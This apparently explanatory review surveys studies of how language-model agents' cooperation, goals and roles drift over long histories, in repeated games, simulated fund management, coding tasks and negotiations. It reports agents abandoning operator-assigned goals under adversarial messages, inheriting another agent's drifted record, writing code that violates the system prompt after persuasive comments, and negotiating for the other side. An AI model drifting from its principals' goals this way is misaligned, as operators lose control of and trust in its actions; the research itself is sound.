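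The games almost certainly ran to their full 500 rounds, and the 99% chance of continuing was only what the agents believed. At that length, 756 games make 378,000 rounds, which matches the number of reasoning records in the paper. Random endings would have left about 75,000 rounds. The paper also quotes an agent's reasoning from round 500 and describes a follow-up test as three runs of 500 rounds each.

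For a test of cooperation this is a good arrangement, since the agents had no final round to anticipate and the incentives therefore did not require the decline. (They did not rule it out either, because defecting is also the best reply to a partner who always defects.)

The cooperation rates compare whole games with different history lengths, so they do not show whether cooperation faded during a game, but the payoffs give some indication. The researchers report the average payoff per round in two ways, once with all rounds counted equally and once with each round counting 1% less than the one before. The second average gives the first 100 rounds about 64% of the weight. In the trust game, mutual cooperation pays 10 points and mutual defection pays 4. With eighty rounds of history, Gemma 3 12B averaged 5.2 points with equal weights and 6.3 with declining weights. It must have earned more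 in the early rounds, so its cooperation probably declined as the game went on.

### Replacing the history

A longer history contains more text and, usually, more defections. To separate their effects, the researchers kept the history at eighty rounds in the trust game but replaced all except the most recent rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The table compares this with the ordinary conditions.

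| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds | 2 real and 78 invented rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7% | 51% | 97% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2% | 45% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10% | 51% | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 38% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 29% | 36% |

The first and last columns have histories of equal length, so the difference between them comes from the content. But replacing a history both hides old defections and adds examples of cooperation. The middle column helps separate these two effects, because those agents also saw two real rounds but no invented ones. For the two Llamas and Gemma, the invented rounds raised cooperation by a further 33 to 47 points, so showing these models a good record evidently had more effect than hiding a bad one alone. For Mistral and GPT-OSS-20B, the invented rounds added only about 8 points.

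In the traveler's dilemma, the researchers also tried an invented record that mixed cooperation and defection in roughly the original proportions. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42% of the time when the record was all-cooperative and 3% when it was mixed. Mistral's rate fell from 52% to 29%, and the two Llamas stayed near 100% with both records.

This is close to the edited-history test that would separate attention decay from the idea that an agent treats past moves as evidence for its next one. The results favour the second explanation. No condition used neutral filler, so length could still have a smaller effect.

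Another ambiguity matters more for a prompted disposition. The invented rounds showed both players cooperating, so an agent might cooperate because it imitates its own past moves or because it has come to trust its partner. If the agent had been instructed to reciprocate, trusting a cooperative partner would be adaptation, but imitating itself regardless of the partner would not. A record in which the agent cooperated and the partner defected would distinguish the two explanations.

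### Giving the partners different memories

When both players see eighty rounds, an agent's low cooperation rate could come from its long memory or from its partner's bad behaviour. The researchers therefore paired an agent that saw two rounds with one that saw eighty. In the trust game, for all five models, the agent with the shorter history cooperated more, by 10 to 28 percentage points. With Llama 4 Scout, it cooperated 32% of the time and its partner 4%. Both players went through the same game, and the agent with the shorter history had the less cooperative partner, so the difference must come from how much of the game each could see.

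The paper also describes players with long memories as spreading distrust through a group, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the public goods game, groups of GPT-OSS-20B agents contributed less once a player with an eighty-round history joined them. However, groups of Llama 4 Scout agents with mixed memory lengths contributed 89% to 90% of the time, more than groups in which every agent saw two rounds of history (83%) or eighty (46%).

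### Removing the written reasoning

In the main experiment, the agents wrote out their reasoning before each move. In another version, they were prompted to give only the move. The difference was most striking in the trust game with eighty rounds of history, where Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 7% of the time with written reasoning and 100% of the time without it.

That example comes from a list in which the researchers chose, for each model, the game where reasoning lowered cooperation the most. The effect is smaller when all 28 combinations are averaged equally. With written reasoning, cooperation fell from 77% at two rounds of history to 50% at eighty. Without it, cooperation fell from 75% to 60%, so reasoning seems to account for only part of the decline. In a few cases, reasoning increased cooperation. With eighty rounds in view, for example, Gemma 3 12B contributed to the public good 53%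 of the time when it reasoned and never when it didn't.

GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma still fell from 97% to 25% in the version without written reasoning. OpenAI trained this model to reason before answering, so asking it for only a move may not have stopped it from doing so.

In the arithmetic experiment by Sinha and colleagues, models that reasoned first could ignore their earlier mistakes. In social dilemmas, reasoning offered no comparable protection and often made things worse. Unlike a wrong sum, which is irrelevant to the next sum, a past defection is evidence about what a partner might do, so an agent that thinks carefully about its history can find good arguments for defecting.

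### Training a model to look ahead

The agents that kept cooperating also wrote more about the future. When agents had eighty rounds of history, words such as "long-term" and "reputation" made up 50% of the strategic vocabulary the researchers counted in the ten stable settings, and 34% in the other eighteen. The rest concerned risk, exploitation and past patterns. This could simply mean that agents describe whatever they are about to do, so the researchers tried to change the reasoning directly.

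The researchers collected reasoning that six models had written in the public goods game, had another model pick out the most forward-looking passages, and trained Mistral 7B on 1,751 of them. With eighty rounds of history, this training raised its cooperation from 50% to almost 100% in the public goods game, from 35% to 100% in the trust game, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma. The training data included no examples from the last three games.

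The researchers take this as evidence that forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation. They did not select passages by the move that followed, but 98% of the forward-looking ones ended in cooperation, so Mistral could have learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead. It also succeeded in games where the cooperative move has a different label, which shows that it learned more than a label, but a general habit of cooperating would carry over to those games too. Training a second copy on passages that were equally cooperative but did not mention the future would help to settle this. Testing the trained model against a partner that always defects would also help, since it has only played against copies of itself.

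A reminder in the prompt can have a more selective effect. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) added one sentence to the prompt saying that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total score. Their agents played thirty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners, some generous and some exploitative. Without the sentence, Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 points more with the generous partners than with the exploitative ones. With it, the difference grew to 80 points, so the model reciprocated more rather than cooperating unconditionally. Llama 3.1 8B hardly responded to the reminder.

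### What this means for a prompted agent

The agents in *The Memory Curse* had no personas. Each had a system prompt instructing it to maximise its total long-run payoff, so it may never have given any weight to its partner's payoff. An agent that stopped cooperating had changed its strategy, but it had no prompted disposition to lose. The study is about the effects of context, so it provides only indirect evidence about prompted dispositions.

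It does show how far the default can move. GPT-OSS-20B's measured default cooperation rate falls from 92% with two rounds of history to 21% with eighty. If an operator told the model to cooperate, and it did so a hypothetical 100% of the time with two rounds and 60% with eighty, the prompt would raise cooperation by 8 points with the short history and by 39 with the long one. The prompt would make more difference with the long history, even though the agent would obey it less often.

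Models such as Llama 3.3 70B cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma anyway once they see any history, so only a selfish prompt would make a useful test for them.

### Prompted cooperators among strangers

In a second experiment, Jung and colleagues did assign a disposition. They formed groups of five agents, all running on the same small open model. In each episode, every agent played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with each of the other four. The agents saw the moves in the current match and an anonymous record of earlier episodes, but they could not tell whether they had played a partner before.

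The researchers compared groups of five agents in which none, two or all five were prompted to act as a "Resilient Cooperator" who does not easily betray. The other agents received no persona.

In all five models, the prompted cooperators cooperated less in mixed groups than in groups made up only of prompted cooperators. The table shows these differences, as well as the differences for agents without a persona between mixed groups and groups where no agent had a persona.

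| Model | Prompted agents: cooperation (points) | Prompted agents: first defection | Agents without a persona: cooperation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −3.5 | 1.0 rounds earlier | +14.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.7 | 1.8 rounds earlier | −11.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | −12.1 | 3.0 rounds earlier | +0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | −19.0 | 3.4 rounds earlier | +11.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −23.5 | 6.5 rounds earlier | −8.9 |

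Although the agents followed the same prompt less in one kind of group than in the other, retaliation of the kind the prompt allowed is adaptation rather than drift. The prompt instructed the agent to treat occasional defections as mistakes, but it also allowed "mild and temporary deterrence", such as defecting for one round, before trying to restore cooperation.

Such retaliation could account for the whole decline. If a partner always defects and the agent alternates between offering cooperation and retaliating, the agent cooperates in five of the ten rounds. In a mixed group, three of a prompted agent's four partners have no persona. If all three always defected and the agent cooperated fully with the fourth, its average cooperation rate would be 62.5%. An agent that cooperates fully among its own kind could therefore lose up to 37.5 points while following this reading of its prompt, and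 the largest observed decline was 23.5 points.

This does not prove that the agents were obedient. Partners without a persona did not always defect, so the permissible decline was smaller than 37.5 points, though we can't tell from the averages how much smaller. The earlier first defections don't show whether the agents were obedient either, because an agent may defect early in response to a partner who defected even earlier. To find out, one would need to know what the agent did after each kind of round. Jung and colleagues measured this in games with scripted partners by comparing cooperation after mutual cooperation with cooperation after being exploited, but those agents had no persona.

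That measure is weak evidence against reversion. By default, Qwen3-8B's cooperation fell by 93 points after a partner exploited it, the largest drop of the five models. If the effect of its cooperative prompt had been fading, a large decline would be expected in a mixed group, yet its decline was the smallest. Gemma, whose default drop was only 14 points, had the largest decline. The comparison is loose because the partners' behaviour also differed between models.

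The prompt forbids defecting merely because the game is about to end, and every agent knew that a match had exactly ten rounds. An agent would clearly be breaking its instruction if it defected in round ten after nine rounds of mutual cooperation, or if it answered a single defection with five of its own. However, the general game instructions worked against the prompt by telling every agent to maximise its total score, as the prompts in some of the fixed-partner games did.

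In a mixed group, the record of earlier episodes also contains more defections. A prompted agent could therefore cooperate less because of what its current partner does or because of what previous partners did. The second influence matters more here because it would carry over into every new match.

### Cooperation that came from the partners

An agent can also cooperate because the people or programs around it do. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of cooperation lasts when the agent's partners change. Groups of ten played a public goods game for ten rounds. Up to two members of each group were scripted to contribute everything they had in every round. The rest were agents running on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, and nobody had told them to be generous.

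The game tripled the contributions and divided them equally among the ten players. Each contributed token paid every player 0.3 tokens, so the contributor lost 0.7 and the other nine gained 2.7 between them. An agent that ignores later rounds contributes if it values each other player's payoff at more than about 0.26 times its own.

Without scripted givers, contributions in the study's reference condition fell by about 3 points per round. Adding one giver nearly stopped the decline, and adding two turned it into a rise of about 1 point per round. These figures exclude the givers' own contributions, so the other agents gave more.

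After round ten, each agent played a single round with "9 new strangers", none of them scripted givers. It received no record of contributions and kept only the last of the belief summaries that agents wrote every three rounds. In this round, agents from generous groups gave no more, on the whole, than agents from ordinary ones. Contributions differed far more by model, with DeepSeek giving about 4 of its 10 tokens, Gemini considerably more, and GPT-4.1 very little.

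The one exception was GPT-4.1, which gave about 2 tokens more than otherwise expected if it had previously been in a group with two givers where everyone could see each player's contributions. Hu and colleagues suggest that only strong social pressure produced lasting learning in this model. Since this was one significant result among many combinations of conditions, it needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

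Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied with their surroundings without internalising a norm of cooperation. The behaviour fits that conclusion, but the design gave the agents very little opportunity to internalise a norm. Playing a game does not change a model's weights, so only the text of the summary could carry the earlier cooperation into the new group. If an agent read in its summary that its old partners were generous, that information was true, but it was about agents it would not meet again.

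The agents' forecasts support this reading. Before each contribution, an agent predicted how much the others would give. When scripted givers were present, agents gave about 4 points less relative to their own predictions. Their contributions rose because the group was more generous, but they were no more willing to give at any expected level of generosity. The weight on others' payoffs in the utility formula need not have changed.

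This makes partner-induced cooperation quite different from a prompted disposition. An agent loses its reason to cooperate when its generous partners leave, whereas a system prompt carries over unchanged to the next game. The return to the default in round 11 is therefore no evidence that a prompt would have lost its influence. It does explain how an agent could seem generous for ten rounds with generous partners and then fall short of its operator's expectations in the eleventh.

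The final round also differed from the earlier ones in that the scripted givers and the transcript were gone, and no rounds followed in which generosity might benefit the agent. Putting an agent prompted to be generous through the same change, and comparing it with the others, would have shown whether a standing instruction keeps an agent generous afterward.

### A new partner in every round

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and changing partners more directly. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played each other in versions of the four games from *The Memory Curse*. They were told to maximise their own points. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, and the agents saw results from the last three rounds.

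The researchers rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what everyone earns if all defect and 1 is what everyone earns if all cooperate.

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 |
| Same partners throughout | 0.59 |
| New partners each round, with their recent results | 0.32 |
| New partners each round, with their recent results and those of their earlier partners | 0.23 |

When their partners changed, the agents lost roughly half of what they had gained from repetition. In theory, selfish players can sustain cooperation in all the repeated arrangements, and Tewolde and colleagues show that an 80% chance of continuing is high enough. But the agents were worse at sustaining it with strangers. Extra information about a stranger's former partners made the outcome worse, even though it should help agents tell a cheat from someone who punished a cheat.

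When partners changed, the agents also cooperated less with someone who had cooperated in the previous round than with someone who had no record. But only first-round partners had no record, so the comparison is also between the first round and later ones. The agents may have become warier of everyone, including new partners who had cooperated, after meeting a few defectors.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers also varied the number of past rounds shown between two and four. A shorter record was associated with more cooperation when partners changed, but made no difference when the partner was fixed. This is compatible with the steep declines in *The Memory Curse*, where most models cooperated fully in the prisoner's dilemma and GPT-OSS-20B's largest drop came between three and five rounds of history.

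None of these agents had a prompted disposition either, so the results describe a default that depends on whether the partner stays.

### People and models with shuffled partners

In an experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues (2022), people played a hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners were shuffled. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, gave five small open models the same payoffs and compared their behaviour with these figures.

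The models did not follow the human pattern. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both conditions. Gemma 7B's cooperation rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Falcon 7B's stayed above 87% in both. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more with shuffled partners than with a fixed one, and Phi Mini's rate rose from 28% to 50%.

The two conditions differed in more than the partner, so the results don't establish that a partner's identity has no effect on these models. With a fixed partner, both players had a memory and the prompt listed all their earlier moves. In the shuffled condition, the prompt told the agent that its opponent would change and left out any history of particular opponents, and the other player had no memory. Each model also had only one run of a hundred rounds per condition. Phi's rise of 22 points could come from the missing history, the different opponent or chance.

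The supposed strangers may have cooperated so often because these agents answered with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. In *The Memory Curse*, models that answered this way and saw no history cooperated in at least 87% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Many models may cooperate by default in this game when they answer without written reasoning, whatever the prompt says about the opponent.

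The comparison with people is a poor guide to whether a disposition persists, because a human participant who meets a stranger still remembers the last ninety rounds, while an agent has only the record of them that its developer includes in the next request.

### What a new partner resets

A model receives its instruction and history afresh with every request, so a change of partner affects it only through the words that announce the change. Suppose an agent has cooperated less and less with a partner over fifty rounds. If the developer then sends the original system prompt, an empty history and a new partner's first move, the agent's cooperation should return to its original level, apart from random variation, because nothing from the fifty rounds can affect it. When the history is cleared for each new partner, a prompted disposition can seem very durable simply because no interaction lasts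 long enough to test it.

An agent resets much less when it meets a new partner if the developer keeps the old transcript in the input. In the invented example, an agent starts with odds of 20 to 1 against behaving as a defector, and 36 recorded defections bring those odds down to even. If the agent carries this record into the next match, it starts that match at even odds, and a few friendly rounds with the new partner add little to a long history. The results with replaced histories are consistent with this, since real models responded strongly to rounds that had never taken place.

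| What the agent takes to the new partner | Likely starting point | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | The same as in round one | Follows from how a model receives its input |
| System prompt and old transcripts | Somewhere between round one and the recorded behaviour | Jung and colleagues, with an anonymous record |
| System prompt and a summary | Depends on what the summary keeps | No direct test with a prompted disposition |
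| Summary without a disposition prompt | Close to the model's default | Hu and colleagues |

The effect of a summary is the hardest to predict. A summary might include "my last partner cheated me", which concerns someone who has left, or "cooperation leaves me worse off", which applies to everyone. The second sentence could undermine a cooperative prompt in every later match, even though it is shorter than the record of a single round of negotiation. The beliefs in the experiment by Hu and colleagues had no significant effect on giving overall, but those agents had no instructions that a summary could contradict.

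Changing partners also helps distinguish drift from adaptation. An agent prompted to reciprocate may rightly defect against a partner that has cheated, but in the first round with a new partner there is nothing to retaliate against. If it defects in that round after an earlier partner cheated, and an unprompted copy with the same history has not changed in the same way, the earlier match has weakened the prompted disposition itself.

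An inexpensive test could have an agent with a reciprocal prompt, and a copy without one, each play fifty rounds against a script that always defects. Each agent would then play against a new script that always cooperates, under three conditions: with no history, with the full transcript of the earlier rounds, and with a summary the agent wrote itself. The agent's first move in each condition would show how much the earlier rounds still affected it, and its later moves would show how quickly a cooperative partner could reverse that effect.

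## Simulated trading and negotiation tasks

A repeated game isolates a single choice, but an agent at work also has to handle emails, price lists and tools. Several experiments gave agents simulated business tasks that lasted from about ten turns of bargaining to more than seventy quarters of trading. The researchers assigned the agents a goal, such as maximising profit, or a role, such as buyer, but not a degree of fairness or generosity, so the results are indirect evidence about prompted social preferences.

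### Three ways to abandon a prompt

Suppose an operator tells a buying agent to bargain hard, but after twenty messages the agent agrees to pay nearly the full asking price. It may have returned to its default behavior, or adopted its partner's role and begun to negotiate for the seller. It may also be pursuing a competing goal from the conversation, such as protecting jobs after the seller wrote that a low price would lead to layoffs. The transcript can look the same in all three cases, but different comparison runs would identify them.

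| Outcome | Comparison that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Return to the default | A buyer without the bargaining instruction pays a similar price |
| Adoption of the partner's role | Giving the partner another role changes the role the buyer takes on |
| Pursuit of a rival goal | Without the messages about jobs, the buyer keeps bargaining hard |

They can also overlap. A model that is generous by default may be especially receptive to a message about jobs.

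### A fund manager with two goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had a model manage the portfolio of a fictional fund. Each quarter, the agent received a budget and a list of stocks, and it used tools to check emissions and to buy and sell. Its system prompt gave it one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The two goals required different purchases. In one sample quarter, for example, analysts forecast growth of 8% to 11% for the polluting companies and less than 2% for the clean ones.

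For thirty quarters, the agent also received messages that favoured the other goal. An agent minimising emissions might read that a competitor had prospered after dropping its environmental rules, or receive an email from a pension fund whose retirees were losing money. No message told the agent to change its goal, but if it started buying stocks that worked against that goal, news articles praised the new strategy. Employees also sent unrelated technical questions to distract it.

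The weak version of the system prompt only stated the goal. The strong version added that this was the agent's "one and only goal", and that the agent should spend its whole budget on that goal and completely ignore the other.

Arike and colleagues scored drift against baseline runs without the messages:

- Action drift is the share of the available budget that the baseline agent invested in the right stocks, minus the same share for the tested agent.
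- Inaction drift is the share of the tested agent's final portfolio in the wrong stocks, minus the same share for the baseline agent. It applies only when the agent starts out owning the wrong stocks.

If the baseline agent invests 80% in the right stocks and the tested agent invests 60%, action drift is 0.2. Negative scores count as zero, which slightly inflates the averages. For example, two runs that differ from their baselines by 0.1 in opposite directions would average 0.05 despite having no overall drift.

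The baseline agent has the goal in its prompt, so these scores measure how far an agent departs from obeying it. Calculating the retained gap would also require a run without an assigned goal. Every baseline run used the strong prompt, so a high score under the weak prompt could partly reflect an agent that followed the goal loosely from the first quarter, rather than a change over time.

The four models date from 2024, so the results are now historical. Under the weak prompt, final action drift was between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal, with scores above 0.9. The strong prompt nearly eliminated drift for both goals.

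All four models drifted further from the goal of profit than from the goal of cutting emissions. This could reflect a default concern for the environment, but Arike and colleagues point out that the messages in the two versions also differed. The experiment had no run that left the agent free to choose, so it measures the pursuit of a rival goal and cannot show how much of that pursuit, if any, is a return to the default.

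### Returning to the original goal

In a harder version, the agent had to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion, and then minimise emissions and sell its polluting stocks. It had to check the fund's value itself to know when to switch. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, and the researchers then scored the next ten. All these runs used the strong prompt.

Longer profit phases led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. In the runs without adversarial messages, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only clean stocks but increasingly failed to sell the polluting ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and about 86,000 tokens.

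Forgetting does not seem to explain the failures. When the researchers asked one Haiku agent at the end what its goal was, it described both phases correctly and said it was now selecting stocks purely for their returns.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the record of the profit phase and measured drift again.

| Record of the profit phase | Effect on later drift |
|---|---|
| One repeated token, same length as the original | Mostly much lower, with little increase at greater lengths |
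| Real user messages with nonsense replies | Rose with the number of nonsense replies |
| No record, but the same portfolio | No clear increase with the length of the phase |
| Another model's record | GPT-4o mini drifted less after Sonnet's record, and Sonnet bought wrong stocks for the first time after GPT-4o mini's |

These results fit the idea that an agent treats its history as evidence of how to continue, and they count against simple attention decay. The nonsense replies are the weakest evidence, because an agent that copies them cannot use its tools and so receives the maximum score even though it has not adopted another goal. Most of the correlations and differences behind the second and fourth rows were not statistically significant. For each model and length, all twenty runs continued from the same profit phase, so one unusual record could have affected all of them.

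### Taking over another agent's record

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt was even more explicit than the earlier strong version because it also told the agent to reinvest its existing holdings. Over thirty quarters of messages against the profit goal, all the newer models showed little or no drift, while GPT-4o mini drifted.

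The researchers then let GPT-4o mini manage the fund for thirty quarters and gave its record to a newer model, which continued for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini without reasoning, which had both resisted similar messages on their own, inherited its drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but pursued it imperfectly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

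This matters when one agent takes over another's files, for example when a company has a cheap model do routine work and pass difficult cases to a stronger one, or upgrades its model partway through a task. Testing the stronger model with an empty history would not reveal the problem. However, every takeover in this test began from the same GPT-4o mini run, and the new model continued the record as if it were its own. The harm might be smaller if a handover note identified the earlier decisions as another agent's.

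Part of the measured drift also came from inherited holdings. Menon and colleagues calculated

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget.

Suppose an agent told to maximise profit inherits $300 million in clean stocks and puts $10 million of new money each quarter into stocks that fit its goal. After ten quarters, it has $100 million in stocks that fit the goal and $300 million in stocks that don't, so its drift score is 0.75 even though every purchase followed the prompt. Most models behaved roughly like this when they took over after a 32-quarter phase of cutting emissions. One Qwen agent called its clean stocks a drag on the portfolio but kept them because it had no explicit order to sell. The agent disobeyed, since the prompt did require it to sell, but being reluctant to undo earlier decisions is different from having a new goal.

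In another test, each model continued from its own record of fifteen quarters spent maximising profit. The researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions, without announcing the change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept buying polluting stocks. With reasoning, it usually switched to the new goal, and in one run it wrote that it had been doing the complete opposite of its mandate.

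### What the instruction hierarchy explains

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks user messages. If drift occurred because a model gave too much weight to later messages, models that follow the hierarchy should resist it. Menon and colleagues tested this by setting the profit goal in the system prompt and then telling the agent to minimise emissions in a user message directly after it.

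| Model | Kept the system goal despite the user's instruction | After GPT-4o mini's drifted record | Switched when its own system prompt changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Always | Recovered | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B | Next most often | Adopted the drift | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Rarely | Adopted the drift, or partly recovered with reasoning | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Rarely, more often with reasoning | Partly recovered with reasoning | Only with reasoning |

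Qwen often kept to the operator's goal when a user contradicted it, but followed a record of past trades that departed from that goal. Gemini did nearly the reverse: it obeyed the user's contrary instruction but ignored its own record when the system prompt changed. At least among these few models, how reliably a model ranks operator instructions above user instructions is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will resist drift. That ranking resolves conflicts between instructions, and a record of past trades isn't an instruction. Testing whether customers can talk an agent out of being fair therefore doesn't show whether a run of unfair deals would have the same effect.

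### A rival goal or the model's own values

When an agent gives up profit after reading about polluted groundwater, the message may have persuaded it or given it an excuse to act on values from its training. Testing each pair of goals in both directions, with and without persuasive messages, helps separate the two explanations.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave agents programming tasks and a system prompt that favoured one value over another, such as data utility over privacy. The code contained comments in favour of the opposite. Each agent completed twelve tasks, and a program checked whether its code followed the prompt.

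When the prompt called for raw user data, GPT-5 mini complied if there were no comments but almost always violated the prompt when comments argued for privacy. When the prompt called for anonymised data, it rarely violated the prompt in response to comments about utility. With a prompt that favoured efficiency over security, its violation rate under pressure rose from zero to 100% by the ninth task. Persuasion and trained values seem to work together in this model, since persuasion alone should have similar effects in both directions, and a simple return to trained values should not require the comments.

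The comments may not have been equally persuasive, though. The strongest privacy comment was a mandatory notice citing fines and external auditors, which an agent could reasonably take for a newer company rule. One utility comment only noted that a model had lost accuracy. Grok Code Fast 1 also drifted the other way, from privacy to utility, so the preferred value differs between models. The study did not include agents given neither instruction, so their default preference has to be inferred from the asymmetry in drift.

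### Buyers who talk like sellers

An agent in a negotiation also has to keep representing its own side. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied agents that abandon their assigned role and take on their partner's. They paired 22 configurations of a customer agent with three seller agents and ran more than 2,500 conversations across the 66 combinations. Three of the four settings were transactions (booking a hotel, buying a car and ordering industrial supplies), and the fourth was a medical consultation.

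Each agent had private objectives. In the hotel setting, the customer gained a point for every dollar it stayed under budget, while the hotel gained points for profit and for selling extras. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether either agent in each completed conversation had spoken or acted in a way that suited the other's role.

In one car sale, the dealer offered a Toyota RAV4 for $35,500 and a backup camera for $500 more. The customer replied that it could include the camera "for you" and keep the total at $35,000. The dealer called this a great deal and started the paperwork.

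The customer was clearly talking like a salesperson, since it had no camera to include. But its confused reply didn't serve the dealer's interests, because it saved the customer $1,000 on the dealer's full price of $36,000. A buyer in its proper role could have made the same offer by asking for the camera and a total of $35,000.

The confusion went further in a supply negotiation. A customer running on OpenAI's o3 needed battery cells, but the supplier's catalogue had no details of them. The customer then wrote a formal proposal to supply 100,000 cells itself, at $3.20 each.

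Across the three transactional settings, echoing rates ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the customer's model. GPT-5 had one of the lowest rates and Gemini 2.5 Flash the highest. Reasoning models echoed in 32.8% of conversations and models without reasoning in 37.7%, and greater reasoning effort made no difference. In the medical setting, only a few models echoed, at rates between 2% and 30%. Human reviewers agreed with the judge, GPT-4o, in 91% of the conversations they checked, but three other judge models found more echoing than GPT-4o. On one sample, GPT-4o found it in 28% of conversations and GPT-4.1 in 46%. The ranking of models is probably more reliable than the exact rates.

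Echoing typically began after seven or more turns, with an average of 7.6. Shekkizhar and colleagues interpret this as attention decay. But conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so it usually began near the end, when the two sides confirm terms and thank each other. Customers may slip into the seller's role because buyers and sellers use similar phrases at that stage. Prolonging the negotiation before a deal is reached would test whether length matters by itself.

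### Is echoing a flaw in the model or in the record?

Having each agent state its role in a separate field with every reply reduced echoing to 9%. This figure is not directly comparable with the overall rates because the researchers tested the format only with GPT and Claude models, not Gemini. Adding role reminders to the agent's earlier messages failed, partly because an agent began copying the reminder into its replies.

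Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that echoing comes from a deeper mismatch between how developers train models and how agents use them. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) found a simpler remedy in conversations between a client with a persona and an adviser. They compared giving each agent a standard transcript with giving it one that labelled every message as its own or its partner's. Human reviewers found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with the standard transcript, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the labelled one.

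At least some echoing therefore comes from how the conversation is recorded rather than from the model's grasp of its role. The remedy might not work in the sales experiments, because each agent already kept its own version of the conversation, with its earlier replies marked as the assistant's, and many still echoed. Luo and Laban also used different models, and their clients were asking for advice rather than haggling over a price.

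The term "echoing" implies that an agent is copying its partner, which may assume too much. A customer agent that asks "Is there anything else I can assist you with today?" could be copying the hotel seller or returning to its default as an AI assistant. The hotel setting cannot separate the two because the seller's role is so similar to that default. Customers accounted for most of the echoing, whereas copying alone should turn sellers into customers about as often as the reverse. Shekkizhar and colleagues attribute the imbalance to training that mostly casts models as service providers. The imbalance favours a return to the default, although the researchers had also chosen seller models that they considered resistant to echoing.

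### From goals and roles to fairness and generosity

An emergency room simulation by Menon and colleagues is the closest of these tasks to a test of social preferences. The system prompt instructed the agent to prioritize insured patients over uninsured ones regardless of their condition. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying in each step, and the agent received reports of deaths, complaints and threats of bad publicity. Over 45 steps, most of the newer models largely followed the insurance rule. When they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had drifted from the rule, all except Qwen returned to it.

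So an agent can keep following an instruction to disregard other people's needs despite many vivid appeals to those needs. But sorting a queue by insurance status is a precise rule, and any error is easy to see. "Treat suppliers fairly" doesn't specify a price or which goals to sacrifice when fairness is expensive. In that respect, it is closer to the weak prompts than the strong ones in the trading simulation, and agents may abandon it more easily.

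While designing their messages, Arike and colleagues found that agents gave in more readily to appeals to help someone, such as a pension fund, than to blunt demands. Such an appeal encourages the agent to put more weight on another party's payoff, so it should work against a selfish prompt. A generous prompt would be more vulnerable to messages about losses to the agent's own side.

If an agent lost track of its role, the effect would depend on its disposition. In the formula U = own payoff + w × other's payoff, a buyer that mistakes the seller's payoff for its own would maximise the seller's payoff plus w times the buyer's. With w = 0, the buyer would switch from seeking the lowest price to seeking the highest. With w = 1, nothing would change, because the agent values both payoffs equally. A preference for an even split would also survive. Echoing would therefore do more harm to an operator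 who wants hard bargaining than to one who wants fairness. The RAV4 customer shows that an agent can start talking like the other side while still pursuing its own side's payoff, so the operator would need to check the prices the agent agrees to as well as how it talks.

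## Deployed agents and long economic relationships

Deployed agents can work for months, while software stops and restarts them, their memories overflow and customers ask for favours. Reports on such agents describe prices, discounts and refunds over long periods, and one traces the loss of a persona to its cause, but none measures a prompted social preference.

### The agent that stopped answering as Paul

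In February 2026, a user sent an ordinary greeting on the chat service Discord to Paul, a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. The agent had previously answered a series of "heartbeats", scheduled automatic messages that prompt an agent to check whether anything needs doing. It replied to the greeting as if Paul were someone else and denied that it could send messages on Discord. When the user pointed out that they were reading its messages there, it went back to normal conversation.

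David Fraile Navarro, who investigated the incident in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, first suspected that the repeated heartbeats had gradually displaced the persona. But the agent never failed in 46 tests with the persona in the system prompt, including a word-for-word replay of the incident.

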